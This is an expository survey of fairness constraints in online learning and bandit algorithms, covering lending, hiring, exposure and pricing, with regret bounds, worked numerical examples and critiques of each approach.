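*Conjunctions* are much harder. Under a conjunction, a borrower repays exactly when she has every feature on some unknown list, such as a degree, a clean driving record and no past default. A lender with no fairness rule can learn the list quickly. It starts by assuming that all d features are necessary, and drops a feature once someone repays without it. Its regret is at most of order k²d. But while it is learning, it may give no chance of a loan to an applicant who would repay, because she lacks a feature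 it wrongly assumes is necessary.

A fair lender cannot pass her over until it is sure, and it learns very little from defaults. A default shows only that at least one of the features the borrower lacked is necessary, and the next applicant may lack a different combination. For some sequences of applicants, a KWIK learner must output "I don't know" 2^d − 1 times, so the worst-case regret of any fair algorithm is at least of order 2^d. With 20 features and two candidates per round, this is about a million, compared with 80, ignoring constant factors.

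### Larger pools and random arrivals

*Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* drops the assumptions that an employer sees exactly one candidate from each group and hires exactly one, which few employers do. Up to k people arrive in each round, from any mixture of groups, and everyone's expected reward is given by the same weighted sum of d features. To fill m places, the algorithm ranks the chains by how high their intervals reach. It accepts whole chains from the top down until it reaches one that is too large for the remaining places, then fills those places by lot from that chain. For example, if there are three places, two people in the top chain and four in the next, the algorithm accepts the top two and gives each of the other four a 1/4 chance of the last place. The regret is of order dkm√T, up to logarithmic factors. If the employer may hire any number of people, the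 algorithm accepts everyone in a chain with someone whose expected reward might be positive, and the regret is of order dk²√T.

The same method improves on the earlier result for separate groups. The regret bound becomes informative after about d²k⁴ rounds instead of d³k⁶. With five features and ten groups, that is 250,000 rounds instead of 125 million, but even 250,000 is more decisions than most employers will ever make. Having infinitely many options can make the problem impossible. If the options form a circle, each one has neighbours so close in value that no amount of data can separate them all. The chain then links every option, and a fair algorithm must choose at random forever.

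*Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* warns that allowing a small share of unfair rounds to save time could permit discrimination against an equally small population. If 1% of rounds include a candidate from some minority, an algorithm allowed to be unfair in 1% of rounds could treat every one of those candidates unfairly.

More recently, Zhang and Wang (2026) found in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* that fairness adds much less regret when the arms are fixed and the circumstances of each choice are random. They consider a video platform that picks one of K creators to show to each arriving viewer. A creator may have a better chance of being shown than another only if her expected reward for that viewer is higher. This must hold in every round for every possible viewer, including kinds of viewer who have not yet arrived. If rewards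 are linear in the viewer's features, this rule raises the lowest achievable worst-case regret from order log T to order log² T. Over a million rounds, the extra factor of log T is about 14.

This extra factor comes from viewers for whom two creators are almost equally good. After t rounds, an ordinary learner cannot tell apart creators whose rewards differ by less than about √(1/t). Such viewers make up a share of about √(1/t), and a wrong choice for one of them loses at most about √(1/t) in reward, so the expected loss in round t is about 1/t, which adds up to log T over T rounds. A fair learner has to be almost certain that one creator is better before favouring them, so it chooses at random unless the rewards differ by more than about √(log T/t). The expected loss in round t is then about log T/t, which adds up to log² T.

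The result depends on the strong assumptions that viewers are independent draws from one population, that near-ties are rare, and that every creator is the best by a clear margin for some share of viewers. The last assumption rules out a creator who is second best for everyone, as well as the ladder behind the k³ bound.

### Shares in proportion to merit

δ-fairness permits a winner to take everything. Liu, Radanovic and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrated Fairness in Bandits*, object that a group with a slightly better average can then get every place, although many of its members are worse than members of other groups. They also object that the rule allows a lottery when one group is far better. Under their alternative, *calibrated fairness*, an arm's chance of selection equals the probability that its reward would turn out to be the highest.

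In their example, one arm always pays 1, and the other pays 2 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. The averages are 1 and 0.8, so a δ-fair lender who knows them may always pick the steady arm. A calibrated lender picks the steady arm 60% of the time and the risky arm 40% of the time, because the risky arm pays more in 40% of rounds. This earns an average of 0.92 per round instead of 1, and the loss per round never shrinks. Since nobody can be perfectly calibrated while still learning, Liu and colleagues measure *fairness regret*, the total amount by which arms' chances of being picked fall short of the calibrated chances. Their algorithm tries every arm a set number of times, then picks arms using simulated rewards drawn from its current beliefs. Its fairness regret is of order (kT)^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. They also limit how differently the algorithm may treat arms with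 similar rewards, a kind of rule that the next section examines.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness of Exposure in Stochastic Bandits*, apply a similar idea to songs, articles and products, whose makers depend on being shown to users. A *merit function* f turns each arm's average reward μ into a positive number, and an arm's chance of selection is its share of the total:

pᵢ = f(μᵢ) / Σⱼ f(μⱼ)

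Suppose three albums have click rates of 10%, 9% and 1%. If merit is simply the click rate, the albums are shown 50%, 45% and 5% of the time, for an average click rate of 9.1%. An ordinary bandit algorithm would eventually show only the first album, for a click rate of 10%. If merit is the square of the click rate, the shares are about 55%, 44.5% and 0.5%. The choice of f determines how steeply opportunity rises with performance, and data cannot determine which f to use.

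Wang and colleagues give algorithms that converge to these shares with fairness regret of order √(KT), up to logarithmic factors, where K is the number of arms. The shortfall in reward is of the same order, but they measure it against the fair shares, so it excludes the clicks permanently lost to proportional exposure. The function f must also stay above some positive minimum and not be too steep. If either condition fails, there are cases in which every algorithm's fairness regret grows in proportion to T.

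Proportional shares can be impossible when several candidates win in each round, as *Fairness of Exposure in Online Restless Multi-armed Bandits* (2024) points out. With two places and merits of 6, 1 and 1, the strongest candidate would need a selection probability of 2 × 6/8 = 1.5. Merit is also harder to define when people work as a team. *Meritocratic Fairness via K-Shapley Values in Budgeted Combinatorial Bandits with Full-Bandit Feedback* (2026) bases merit on how much a candidate contributes to possible teams, and makes selection chances proportional to merit. Team size can vary between rounds, so the paper rescales its measure of unfairness so that a small team does not score better merely because it has fewer places to fill.

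Guaranteed shares also slow down a trial whose only purpose is to find the best arm. Russo and Vannella (2024), in *Fair Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence*, calculate how much longer the trial takes when each arm must get a minimum share of the observations. Suppose one arm is better than four equally good others. The fastest trial gives the best arm a third of the observations and the others a sixth each. By their formula, guaranteeing each of the four weaker arms 20% makes the trial about 11% longer. Guaranteeing them 24% each leaves only 4% for the best arm, and the trial takes more than three times as long as the fastest one.

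### When measured reward is a poor guide to merit

All of these rules treat the reward that the decision-maker records as the candidate's merit. If managers underrate the work of one group, an algorithm that learns from their ratings will learn the same prejudice. Once it has, δ-fairness forbids it from giving an underrated candidate a better chance than a rival with higher ratings, even if she is the better worker.

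The rule's designers accept much of this criticism. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* assumes an accurate measure of quality and does not promise to correct past inequities or biased data. It presents the rule as a minimum standard for a fair process, and one that may not be enough by itself. Kannan and colleagues also write that the rule follows apparent merit and does not address inequities "outside the model".

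Joseph and colleagues' original model gives each population its own function, so the algorithm can learn that a test score means less among wealthy applicants who had private tutors than among poorer applicants who did not. This corrects for one kind of bias, in which features mean different things in different groups, but the algorithm still needs unbiased outcomes to learn from.

Zhang and Wang study outcomes that someone has tampered with, as when sellers inflate their own ratings. They show that a small amount of early tampering can give one of two equally good arms a lasting advantage. Because the arms are equally good, favouring one loses no reward, so a check on regret would not reveal the problem. They propose exploring for longer and requiring stronger evidence before favouring anyone. With linear rewards, this method keeps the rule intact with regret of order log² T + C, where C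 is a known limit on the total distortion. It works for occasional manipulation but not for steady prejudice. If every rating of some group is 0.05 too low, C grows in proportion to the number of ratings, and the regret bound may no longer be sublinear.

Another response is to compare people only with others in their own group. Grazzi, Akhavan and colleagues (2022), in *Group Meritocratic Fairness in Linear Contextual Bandits*, propose choosing the candidate whose rank within their own group is highest. They intend this for groups whose rewards are lower because of discrimination or poverty, and for cases such as a university choosing between researchers in different subjects, where citation counts are not comparable.

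Suppose scores in group A are spread evenly from 50 to 100, and scores in group B from 30 to 80. A candidate from A with a score of 80 has done better than 60% of her group. A candidate from B with a score of 70 has done better than 80% of hers, so she gets the job if candidates are chosen by their rank within their own group. If one candidate from each group applies in every round, choosing by score alone would pick group B 18% of the time. Choosing by rank picks each group half the time and lowers the average score of those hired from 76.8 to 73.3. With any number of groups, if the candidates are independent and their rewards vary continuously, choosing by rank gives every group the same chance in every round, so the rule implies demographic parity.

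This also makes learning easier, because a policy that keeps choosing from every group collects data on all of them without a separate exploration phase. Grazzi and colleagues' algorithm estimates how features determine reward, uses this to estimate each candidate's rank, and picks the candidate with the highest estimated rank. Its total shortfall in rank is at most of order K³ + √(dT), up to logarithmic factors, where K is now the number of candidates per round.

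*Simultaneously Achieving Group Exposure Fairness and Within-Group Meritocracy in Stochastic Bandits* (2024) takes a less drastic approach. It guarantees each group a minimum amount of exposure and divides each group's exposure among its members in proportion to merit. If merit is simply the average reward, a bias that lowers all of a group's ratings by the same percentage doesn't change this division.

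Ranking within groups assumes that score differences between groups don't reflect merit. If they partly reflect how well people will do the job, the employer loses performance and some stronger candidates lose to weaker ones. Ranking within groups also doesn't help people who are rated unfairly compared with others in their own group, such as older women in a group defined only by sex.

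## Treating similar people alike when similarity must be learned

Ranking people by measured reward, whether across groups or within them, assumes that reward shows who deserves what. Individual fairness, proposed by Dwork and colleagues, allows a separate standard for who counts as alike. Under its distance d(x, x′), two university applicants could be alike because they did equally well given the schools they went to, even if one will probably get lower grades at university. But someone has to define that distance for every possible pair of applicants, and few admissions officers could do so.

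An officer may still recognise an unfair pair of decisions. Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, design an algorithm that learns from such judgements.

### An auditor who reports unfair pairs

In their model, k people arrive in each round and the algorithm picks one of them, giving person i probability πᵢ. A person's expected reward is a weighted sum of d features, with unknown weights. (As in the previous section, d on its own is the number of features.) An auditor looks at the probabilities and names every pair for which

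|πᵢ − πⱼ| > d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

She does not say how large the excess is. The bounds below hold for any order of arrivals, including one that an adversary picks.

The model relies on the strong assumption that the auditor's judgements exactly fit a *Mahalanobis distance*, d(x, x′) = ‖Ax − Ax′‖, where A is a fixed matrix that she never has to state. This is the straight-line distance after A has rescaled and combined the features. For example, if A doubles exam scores and ignores home addresses, two applicants whose scores differ by 0.1 are 0.2 apart wherever they live. The squared distance is a weighted sum with d² unknown weights for d features, so the algorithm can learn it from examples.

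Each round then goes as follows:

1. The algorithm guesses the distance between every two people present and makes an optimistic estimate of each person's reward.
2. It chooses the probabilities with the highest estimated reward for which no pair's gap exceeds the guessed distance.
3. If the auditor reports a pair, the guess for that pair was too large.
4. If she does not report a pair whose gap equals the guessed distance, the guess was not too large. If the gap was smaller than the guess, the algorithm learns nothing about that pair.

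Suppose the algorithm guesses a distance of 0.3 and gives two people chances of 0.6 and 0.3, a difference of 0.3. If a violation is reported, the true distance is below 0.3; otherwise, it is at least 0.3. The absence of a report is informative because a guess that is too small never causes a violation and only reduces the reward.

Gillen and colleagues' algorithm estimates rewards optimistically, but it guesses distances using a form of binary search in many dimensions, which limits how often a guess can be badly wrong. The algorithm would have the most room to earn reward if it assumed the largest distances that fit the past reports, but a new report might then rule out only a small part of the remaining possibilities.

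"Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric" proves that, with k people per round and d features, the number of violations larger than ε is at most of order k²d² log(d/ε). If ε is 1/(k³T), where T is the number of rounds, the regret is of order k²d² log(kdT) + d√T log T, compared with the best policy that never breaks the auditor's rule. With this ε, two people per round and five features, the bound on violations is about 1,300 for 10,000 rounds and 1,750 for a million, ignoring constants.

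### Learning without a formula for similarity

Real judgements of similarity may not fit any such formula. An auditor might see no relevant difference between a nurse and a paramedic, or between a paramedic and a firefighter, but a large one between the nurse and the firefighter. These judgements violate the triangle inequality, which every true distance must satisfy. In *Metric-Free Individual Fairness in Online Learning*, Bechavod, Jung and Wu (2022) require only that d be symmetric and never negative, and they allow it to change from round to round.

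They also give the auditor less to do. The lender may accept any number of the k applicants, each with probability π(x), and the auditor looks for a pair with

|π(x) − π(x′)| > d(x, x′) + α

where α is a tolerance. If there are several such pairs, she names any one of them. The lender has full feedback in this model.

The algorithm never estimates d. When the auditor reports that x₁ had too large an advantage over x₂, the lender's loss for that round becomes

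expected classification errors + C × [π(x₁) − π(x₂)]

We can see why this works by comparing the lender with a policy that meets a slightly stricter tolerance, α − ε, in every round. That policy's gap on the reported pair is at most d(x₁, x₂) + α − ε, while the lender's is more than d(x₁, x₂) + α. The unknown distance cancels, so the lender's penalty is at least Cε higher. The lender can make at most k fewer errors in the round, so if C = (k + 1)/ε, its combined loss in a round with a violation is at least 1 higher than the stricter policy's. Keeping the combined loss low should then keep violations rare.

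An ordinary online classification algorithm can minimise this loss, even though it wasn't designed for fairness. After a report, the lender adds C fictitious copies of x₁ to the data, labelled as having defaulted, and C copies of x₂, labelled as having repaid. To reduce its errors on these copies, the algorithm lowers x₁'s chance and raises x₂'s. With ten applicants per round and ε = 0.05, C is 220, so one report adds 440 fictitious people to the ten real ones.

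Such a large penalty weakens the guarantee. For one standard algorithm, the bound on both regret and violations is (C + k)√(T ln N), where N is the number of classification rules considered. With 1,000 rules and the numbers above, the bound on violations exceeds the number of rounds until about round 365,000.

The bound on violations also needs an assumption that Bechavod, Jung and Wu added after finding an error in their original proof. Over the rounds without violations, the lender must make at least as many errors in total as the best policy within the stricter tolerance. Otherwise, greater accuracy in those rounds could offset violations in others. They consider the assumption reasonable when every round brings a similar mix of people. An inequality in Bechavod and Roth suggests another solution. The lender can avoid at most kT errors in total, so a penalty C that grows with T eventually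 outweighs any reduction in errors, although it also increases regret.

If applicants are independent draws from one population, the results extend to people who never appear in the same round. A lender could stop learning after T rounds and use the average of all its past policies. For two random applicants, the probability that their gap exceeds d(x, x′) + α + λ is then at most λ, which shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/4). After 10,000 rounds, λ is 0.1 times a constant.

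### Auditors who disagree

A single auditor has her own biases, and the people affected might never agree on which auditor to trust. Bechavod and Roth instead use a panel of m auditors, whose members can change from round to round. A pair counts as a violation if at least a share γ of the panel objects. This requires every member to object when γ = 1, but only one member when γ is 1/m or less.

Suppose five auditors judge the distance between two applicants to be 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, with α = 0.05 and γ = 0.6, so that three objections make a violation. The auditor who chose 0.2 objects once the gap exceeds 0.25. Both stricter auditors already object at that point, so the panel's verdict on this pair always matches hers. Bechavod and Roth prove that every pair has such a pivotal auditor, whatever policy the lender uses. The pivotal auditor may differ between pairs, since someone who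 is strict about income may be lenient about gaps in employment. A panel therefore behaves like a single auditor on each pair, and the argument from the combined loss still applies.

Bechavod and Roth also allow for one-sided feedback. The lender scores itself 0 for accepting someone who repays, 1 for accepting someone who defaults and 1/2 for refusing anyone. The lender can always observe this score, which ranks classification rules in the same order as their true errors. The auditors' reports need no adjustment, because the auditors judge applicants' probabilities of acceptance, which refused applicants also have.

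*Monotone Individual Fairness* allows any rule under which an extra objection can never cancel a violation, in place of the fixed share γ. For instance, a panel could require objections from its chair and one other member, but it could not count a violation only when exactly one member objects. Under any such rule, every pair still has a pivotal auditor.

The paper's algorithm adjusts the weight of the fairness penalty as it runs. With full feedback, its regret is of order √T and its violations are of order T^(3/4). Ignoring constants, these are 100 and 1,000 for 10,000 rounds. With one-sided feedback, the orders are T^(2/3) and T^(5/6), or about 460 and 2,150. A lender can also accept more regret to get fewer violations. With full feedback, allowing regret of order T^(3/4) reduces violations to order T^(5/8), or about 320.

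The new algorithm also needs much less computation. Earlier algorithms of this kind had to solve T ordinary training problems in every round. With full feedback, this one solves about 1/α² per round (100 when α is 0.1), up to constants and logarithms.

### A policy that is smooth over everyone who might apply

All of these auditors compare people who arrive together, so an auditor has nothing to report when people arrive one at a time. Xue and colleagues avoid this problem by constraining the whole policy. If p(x) is the chance that the policy gives to a person with features x, then

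|p(x) − p(x′)| ≤ L‖x − x′‖, for every possible x and x′

The decision-maker chooses L and the measure of distance in advance. Since nobody has to learn the distance, every policy can satisfy the constraint from the first round on.

Suppose a lender sees a single score that is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and accepting someone with score x earns x − 0.5 on average. Without the constraint, the lender would accept everyone above 0.5 and refuse everyone below. If L = 5, two people whose scores differ by 0.1 can have chances at most 0.5 apart. The best policy then rises in a straight line from 0 at a score of 0.4 to 1 at a score of 0.6:

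| Score | Chance with a sharp cutoff | Chance with L = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.45 | 0% | 25% |
| 0.49 | 0% | 45% |
| 0.51 | 100% | 55% |
| 0.55 | 100% | 75% |
| 0.60 | 100% | 100% |

The band is 0.2 wide, so a fifth of applicants face a lottery. On average, 5% of all applicants get the less profitable decision. This costs the lender little because these applicants are close to the cutoff, where accepting and refusing are worth almost the same. In this example, the cost per applicant is 1/(24L²) whenever L is above 1. For L = 5 that is 1/600, or about 1.3% of the average profit of 1/8 with the sharp cutoff. Doubling L would halve the width of the band and cut the cost to a quarter.

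With d > 1 features, the cutoff becomes a boundary with d − 1 dimensions, and the best policy depends on where people are concentrated. If one stretch of the boundary has many applicants just on the profitable side and few on the other, the lender profits by raising everyone's chances of a loan there. Elsewhere, lowering them may be more profitable. A fair lender therefore has to learn how the best probability varies along the boundary, while a lender with no fairness constraint only needs to know which side each person is on.

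After n people, the error in learning such a function is of order n^(−1/(d−1)) when d is at least 4. Adding this up over T rounds gives T^((d−2)/(d−1)), so the total regret, up to logarithmic factors, is of order

√T + T^((d−2)/(d−1)), for d ≥ 4

With three features or fewer, only the √T term remains. For 10,000 rounds and five features, √T is 100 and the fairness term is 10,000^(3/4) = 1,000. Xue and colleagues prove that no fair algorithm can achieve a better rate when distance is the sum of the differences in each feature. The proofs require a small L, below 1 for the lower bound, so a policy as steep as L = 5 may behave differently.

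Their main algorithm starts by giving everyone a 50% chance, which satisfies the constraint for any L. It updates its policy each time the number of rounds doubles. At each update, it finds the most profitable probabilities that keep every pair of past arrivals within the limit, and extends them to everyone who might arrive later. When features vary continuously, randomizing near the boundary keeps providing data on both decisions, so the algorithm needs no further exploration.

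In simulations with up to four features, regret grew roughly as √T, although the theoretical rate for four features is T^(2/3). Xue and colleagues suspect that regret grew more slowly because the best probability was 50% everywhere along the boundary, which left no variation to learn. When they simulated a population in which this probability varied, regret grew at about T^0.65, close to the theoretical rate.

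They also ran the algorithm on two real datasets, predicting whether people earned more than $50,000 and whether job applicants were employed. Over 32,768 rounds, loosening L from 0.25 to 4 raised accuracy from 74.3% to 76.8% on the income data and from 54.0% to 57.5% on the employment data. These figures show how much smoothness reduces accuracy, but they are weak evidence about fairness. The experiment compressed each person's record, including age and education, into three statistical summaries and used those to measure similarity. Nobody had judged that people with similar summaries deserved similar treatment. The algorithm also had full feedback, which a lender would not have.

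### Auditors, lotteries and the passage of time

The work on auditors is theoretical, and the algorithms would be demanding for human auditors. An auditor has to judge exact probabilities before the next round. Ten applicants form 45 pairs, and though she needs to name only one unfair pair, she has to consider all 45 before she can say there is none.

Her prejudices also become part of the standard. If she sees a large difference between equally qualified men and women, she will not object when the lender treats them differently, and the algorithm will count this as fair. A panel helps unless most of its members share the same prejudice. Dwork and colleagues wanted the measure of similarity to be open to public argument, but the metric-free methods never produce a measure to inspect, so critics can argue only about individual reports or about who sits on the panel.

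The regret bounds compare the lender only with policies that the auditors would accept, so they cannot show whether the auditors are too strict. If an auditor considered everyone alike, the lender would have to give everyone nearly the same chance and could still have low regret.

Whether a lottery is fairer than a cutoff depends on how reliably the scores distinguish applicants. With L = 5, applicants with scores of 0.499 and 0.501 have almost equal chances, but they still receive opposite decisions about half the time. Unlike a cutoff, the lottery can also give a loan to a weaker applicant and refuse a stronger one, which has a 6% chance of happening when their scores are 0.45 and 0.55. This is easier to defend if the scores are too imprecise to tell the two apart reliably, but the stronger applicant has a good complaint if they are precise. A lottery can also reward persistence, since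 someone with a 50% chance who may apply three times has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

Smoothness within each round also does not prevent a lender from refusing an applicant in March and approving an identical one in June. With L = 5, if the lender's estimate of the best cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.45 between those months, the chance of approval for a score of 0.45 rises from 25% to 50%. Xue and colleagues leave this problem to future work. Gillen and colleagues compare people only within a round, so that the algorithm's early, uninformed choices do not bind it forever. They add that if the constraint also applied across rounds, no algorithm that starts without knowing the distance could guarantee both vanishing average regret and a sublinear number of violations.

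## Keeping faith with earlier decisions

The impossibility that Gillen and colleagues describe applies to a lender who has to discover the measure of similarity. *Individual Fairness in Hindsight* (Gupta and Kamble, 2021) assumes that everyone already agrees on the measure, so the lender only has to learn which decisions pay. Whether it can do so at a reasonable cost depends on whether applicants may compare themselves with everyone or only with those who came before them.

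Decisions in this model are amounts between 0 and 1, such as the size of a loan, and everyone prefers a larger amount. (For prices or prison terms, one reverses the scale.) Let aₜ be the amount in round t, xₜ the applicant's features, d the agreed distance and L a constant. *Fairness across time* requires

|aₜ − aₛ| ≤ L × d(xₜ, xₛ), for every pair of rounds s and t

*Fairness in hindsight* protects only the newcomer:

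aₜ ≥ aₛ − L × d(xₜ, xₛ), for every s ≤ t

Suppose an earlier applicant got a loan of 0.6, and L × d is 0.1 for her and today's applicant. Fairness across time requires today's loan to be between 0.5 and 0.7, while fairness in hindsight only requires it to be at least 0.5. Identical applicants are at distance zero, so fairness across time fixes their loan forever, but fairness in hindsight lets it rise and never fall. Gupta and Kamble allow L to grow with the time between two decisions, but this changes nothing for identical applicants, since L × d is still zero. They refuse to count time itself as a difference between people, because a lender could then treat someone from one group generously, later treat a similar person from another group harshly, and give the date as its reason.

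A lender who already knows how each kind of applicant will perform can use the most profitable Lipschitz rule in every round, and doing so satisfies both requirements. Gupta and Kamble prove that no policy under either requirement can earn more than this rule by over a fixed total, however many applicants arrive. The choice between the two requirements matters only when the lender still has to learn how applicants will perform.

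### A bank in a new market

In Gupta and Kamble's example, a bank enters a new market and sees only each applicant's age. It does not know whether default becomes more or less likely with age. If the first applicant is 18, fairness across time requires the bank to lend the same amount to every later 18-year-old applicant.

Suppose the bank earns 20% when a borrower repays and loses the whole loan when one defaults. If 5% of 18-year-olds default, each unit lent to them earns 0.14 on average, and the bank should lend the maximum of 1. If 30% default, each unit loses 0.16, and it should lend nothing. Compared with the best loan, a first loan of size a costs the bank 0.14 × (1 − a) per 18-year-old in the first case and 0.16 × a in the second. The best compromise is a loan of about 0.47, which costs about 0.075 in either case. The bank is about 750 units short after 10,000 such applicants and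 about 7,500 short after 100,000, even though it learned which case it was in long before then.

Gupta and Kamble prove that regret grows in proportion to T whenever two of the possible models of the market have different best rules.

### Starting small

Under fairness in hindsight, the bank can correct a loan that was too small. Gupta and Kamble's algorithm, *Cautious Fair Exploration*, relies on this. It starts from a finite list of models of how people repay, one of which is true, and works as follows:

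1. Lend the same small amount, ε, to every applicant.
2. After each outcome, recalculate how well each model explains the results. Stop once one model has proved at least T times as likely as each of its rivals.
3. Treat that model as true from then on, and use the most profitable Lipschitz rule that gives nobody less than ε.

Nobody gets less than a similar person who came before her, because everyone gets ε at first, and the later rule is fixed and never gives less than ε. With two models, the chance of settling on the wrong one is at most 1/T, so a mistake that lasts for the rest of the stream adds at most a constant to the expected regret.

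The difficulty is choosing ε. People who should get nothing will get ε for as long as the bank operates, so a large ε is expensive. But if almost anyone can repay a very small loan, a small ε teaches the bank little. Suppose the information from one loan shrinks in proportion to ε^M. Learning then takes about log T / ε^M rounds, and honouring the small loans afterwards costs up to about εT. Setting ε = T^(−1/(M+1)) balances the two and gives

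Regret = O(T^(M/(M+1)) log T)

For 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the figures are:

| M | Example | ε | Rounds of learning | Later cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Age affects repayment equally at every loan size | 0.0001 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 | Default rates fall to zero in proportion to the loan | 0.01 | 920 | 100 |
| 2 | Some people always default, and only the effect of age shrinks with the loan | 0.046 | 4,300 | 460 |

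The same analysis covers a bank that offers one fixed loan and decides only the chance of approval. The bank learns nothing from refusals, so the information it gains is proportional to that chance, M is 1, and regret is of order √T log T. If the most profitable rule gives everyone at least some fixed chance whichever model is true, the bank can explore at that chance, and regret falls to order log T. But linear regret is unavoidable if loans below a certain size reveal nothing and the bank should lend nothing under one model and the maximum under another.

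No algorithm that is fair in hindsight can do much better than these rates in general. Gupta and Kamble construct cases in which any such algorithm that performs well whichever model is true has regret of at least about T^(M/(M+1)), or log T when M is 0. A bank that cannot take back an increase needs strong evidence before it makes one. It gathers that evidence slowly while its loans are small, and forgoes profit in the meantime if the applicants are good. In the constructed case with M above 0, a bank with no fairness requirement could make one full loan, learn the truth from the result and lose at most 1 in total.

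The bank must also know in advance how long it will operate. Algorithms can usually avoid this requirement by planning for a short horizon and then restarting with one twice as long, but here restarting with a smaller ε would mean cutting someone's loan. In one of Gupta and Kamble's examples, a full loan gains or loses 1, and the probability of a gain is either 75% or 25%. By their formula, the bank needs about 17 rounds of small loans if it will make 10,000 decisions and about 25 if it will make a million. The longer stream needs more rounds because a mistaken increase would last longer. A bank that increases loans sooner, to do well in the first few rounds, risks regret of nearly order T over the whole stream.

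### Searching for a price that can only fall

Salem and colleagues extend the idea to any static rule that compares what groups receive. Under *fairness at the time of decision*, a group's treatment today must satisfy the static rule when compared with every combination of decisions made so far. For example, if the static rule is that no group may get less than 90% of what another gets, a group's terms today must be at least 90% of the best terms that any group has ever had.

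Some algorithms are designed for a rule under which one group's terms may be worse than another's by at most a set amount, and no group's terms may get worse over time. A shop following this rule can never raise a group's price. Ordinary methods of finding the most profitable price try prices above and below it and gradually narrow the range. A shop that can only cut prices has to start above the most profitable price and work down, and if it cuts too far, it can't raise the price again.

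The solution is to measure how fast revenue is changing and take each step from an earlier, higher price. Suppose a shop that charges p, between 0 and 1, sells to a share 1 − p of its customers. Revenue per customer is p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5, but the shop knows only that the slope of the revenue curve changes by at most 2 per unit of price. It charges 1.0 and then 0.9, and revenue rises from 0 to 0.09, an average slope of 0.9. The slope is zero at the best price, so a price with a slope of 0.9 is at least 0.9/2 = 0.45 above the best one. The true slope at 1.0 is steeper than the average, so the shop can safely subtract 0.45 from 1.0 and charge 0.55. If it subtracted 0.45 from its current price of 0.9, it would land on 0.45 and could never return to 0.5.

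The distance between the two prices, here 0.1, is the *lag*, and it limits how close the shop can get to the best price. If the shop measures again at 0.65 and 0.55, the slope is 0.2, and a step of 0.1 from 0.65 leads back to 0.55. The shop must then either stop there, with revenue 1% below the maximum, or use a shorter lag. But when sales vary randomly, a reliable measurement with lag δ takes about 1/δ⁴ customers at each price, so halving the lag requires 16 times as many customers.

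A fixed lag therefore adds regret of about 1/δ⁴ during the search and δ² per round afterwards. The best choice, δ = T^(−1/6), gives total regret of order T^(2/3). Salem and colleagues improve on this with an adaptive method that keeps the lag long while the price is far from the best one and shortens it as the price falls toward it. Before each move, the method tests an intermediate price to decide whether the lag is still suitable. Its regret is of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, which is also the best rate without a fairness requirement.

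With two groups, such as students and other adults, the algorithm lowers one group's price until it is close to its best value or reaches the permitted gap, then turns to the other group. If one group's price is close to its best value and the gap prevents the other's from going lower, both prices fall together. Regret is still of order √T. For N groups, Salem and colleagues use a simpler algorithm with a fixed lag. They prove a regret bound of order N³T^(2/3) and conjecture that √T is possible. With five groups, the proven bound falls below the number of rounds only after about two million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms.

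These rates require a revenue curve whose slope does not change too abruptly and is steep wherever revenue is far below the maximum. Earlier research cited by Salem and colleagues shows that if a shop knows only that revenue has a single peak and changes at a limited rate, never raising a price makes learning substantially more expensive.

Salem and colleagues tested the one-group method using a British online retailer's sales records. They fitted a straight-line demand curve to each of the 37 products with at least 1,000 entries and kept the 35 with usable results. On average, the lines explained about 65% of the variation in quantities sold. They simulated revenue on a scale from 0 to 1 with random noise (σ = 0.4). For comparison, they also ran a standard gradient method and UCB with 15 possible prices. Both repeatedly moved prices in the forbidden direction, a similar number of times by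 round 3,000, though UCB did so mostly in the early rounds. The price path they show for their own method moves in only one direction.

The experiment confirms that ordinary learning algorithms often break the rule, but it is an easy test of the new method. Straight-line demand guarantees the kind of revenue curve the theory requires, and the experiment has only one group, so there is no gap between groups to control. The tested version also took fewer samples per price than the proof requires, because the required number can be large relative to a realistic run. In a separate simulation with two artificial groups and 10,000 rounds, one group slightly overshot its own best value, although the pair did not overshoot the best combination allowed under the rule.

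### Precedent and remembered prices

Gupta and Kamble defend the one-way comparison by pointing to institutions that already make it. Where courts follow precedent, a ruling binds later decisions in similar cases but seldom reopens earlier ones. Gupta and Kamble also cite research by Bolton, Warlop and Alba, who found that customers judge a price against past prices and see an increase as unfair unless higher costs explain it. In an earlier version of the paper, Gupta and Kamble (2018) also give a practical reason. European data protection law lets people contest decisions that an algorithm made alone, and a company that treats a newcomer worse than a similar predecessor gives her ready evidence of discrimination.

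The comparison with courts is only partly convincing. Precedent limits leniency as well as severity, so a court that follows it strictly is closer to fairness across time, and higher courts can overrule it. Gupta and Kamble also observe that the law often starts out strict on new issues and relaxes later, as when a legislature decriminalises something. But legislatures also tighten rules. The research on prices supports a one-way rule more directly, since customers resent increases. However, those customers accept increases justified by costs, which fairness in hindsight would not allow.

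### People who arrive early

Cautious Fair Exploration gives early applicants worse terms by design. A reliable borrower who applies in the first weeks gets a loan of size ε, while an identical borrower who applies later may get a full loan. Fairness in hindsight therefore does not help an applicant whom the lender refused early on.

With M = 1 and 10,000 applicants, about 920 people get a loan 1% of the full size, which may be useless to them. Gupta and Kamble acknowledge that these people may belong disproportionately to one group, for instance if the first applicants to a new loan programme are the most desperate. Suppose two groups each make up half of all applicants, but one accounts for 70% of the first 920. About 13% of that group then get the tiny loan, compared with 5.5% of the other group. Gupta and Kamble think it unlikely that a lender in this position can learn to make good decisions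 while satisfying both group fairness and fairness in hindsight.

They also consider whether people would wait for better terms, and argue that someone who needs a loan usually cannot wait long. Salem and colleagues prove that limited waiting raises regret by only a constant factor for their one- and two-group algorithms, provided the algorithm takes more samples at each price and nobody can move in the arrival order by more than a number of places that grows more slowly than (log T)^(5/2). This protects the lender's profits but does not help people who could not wait.

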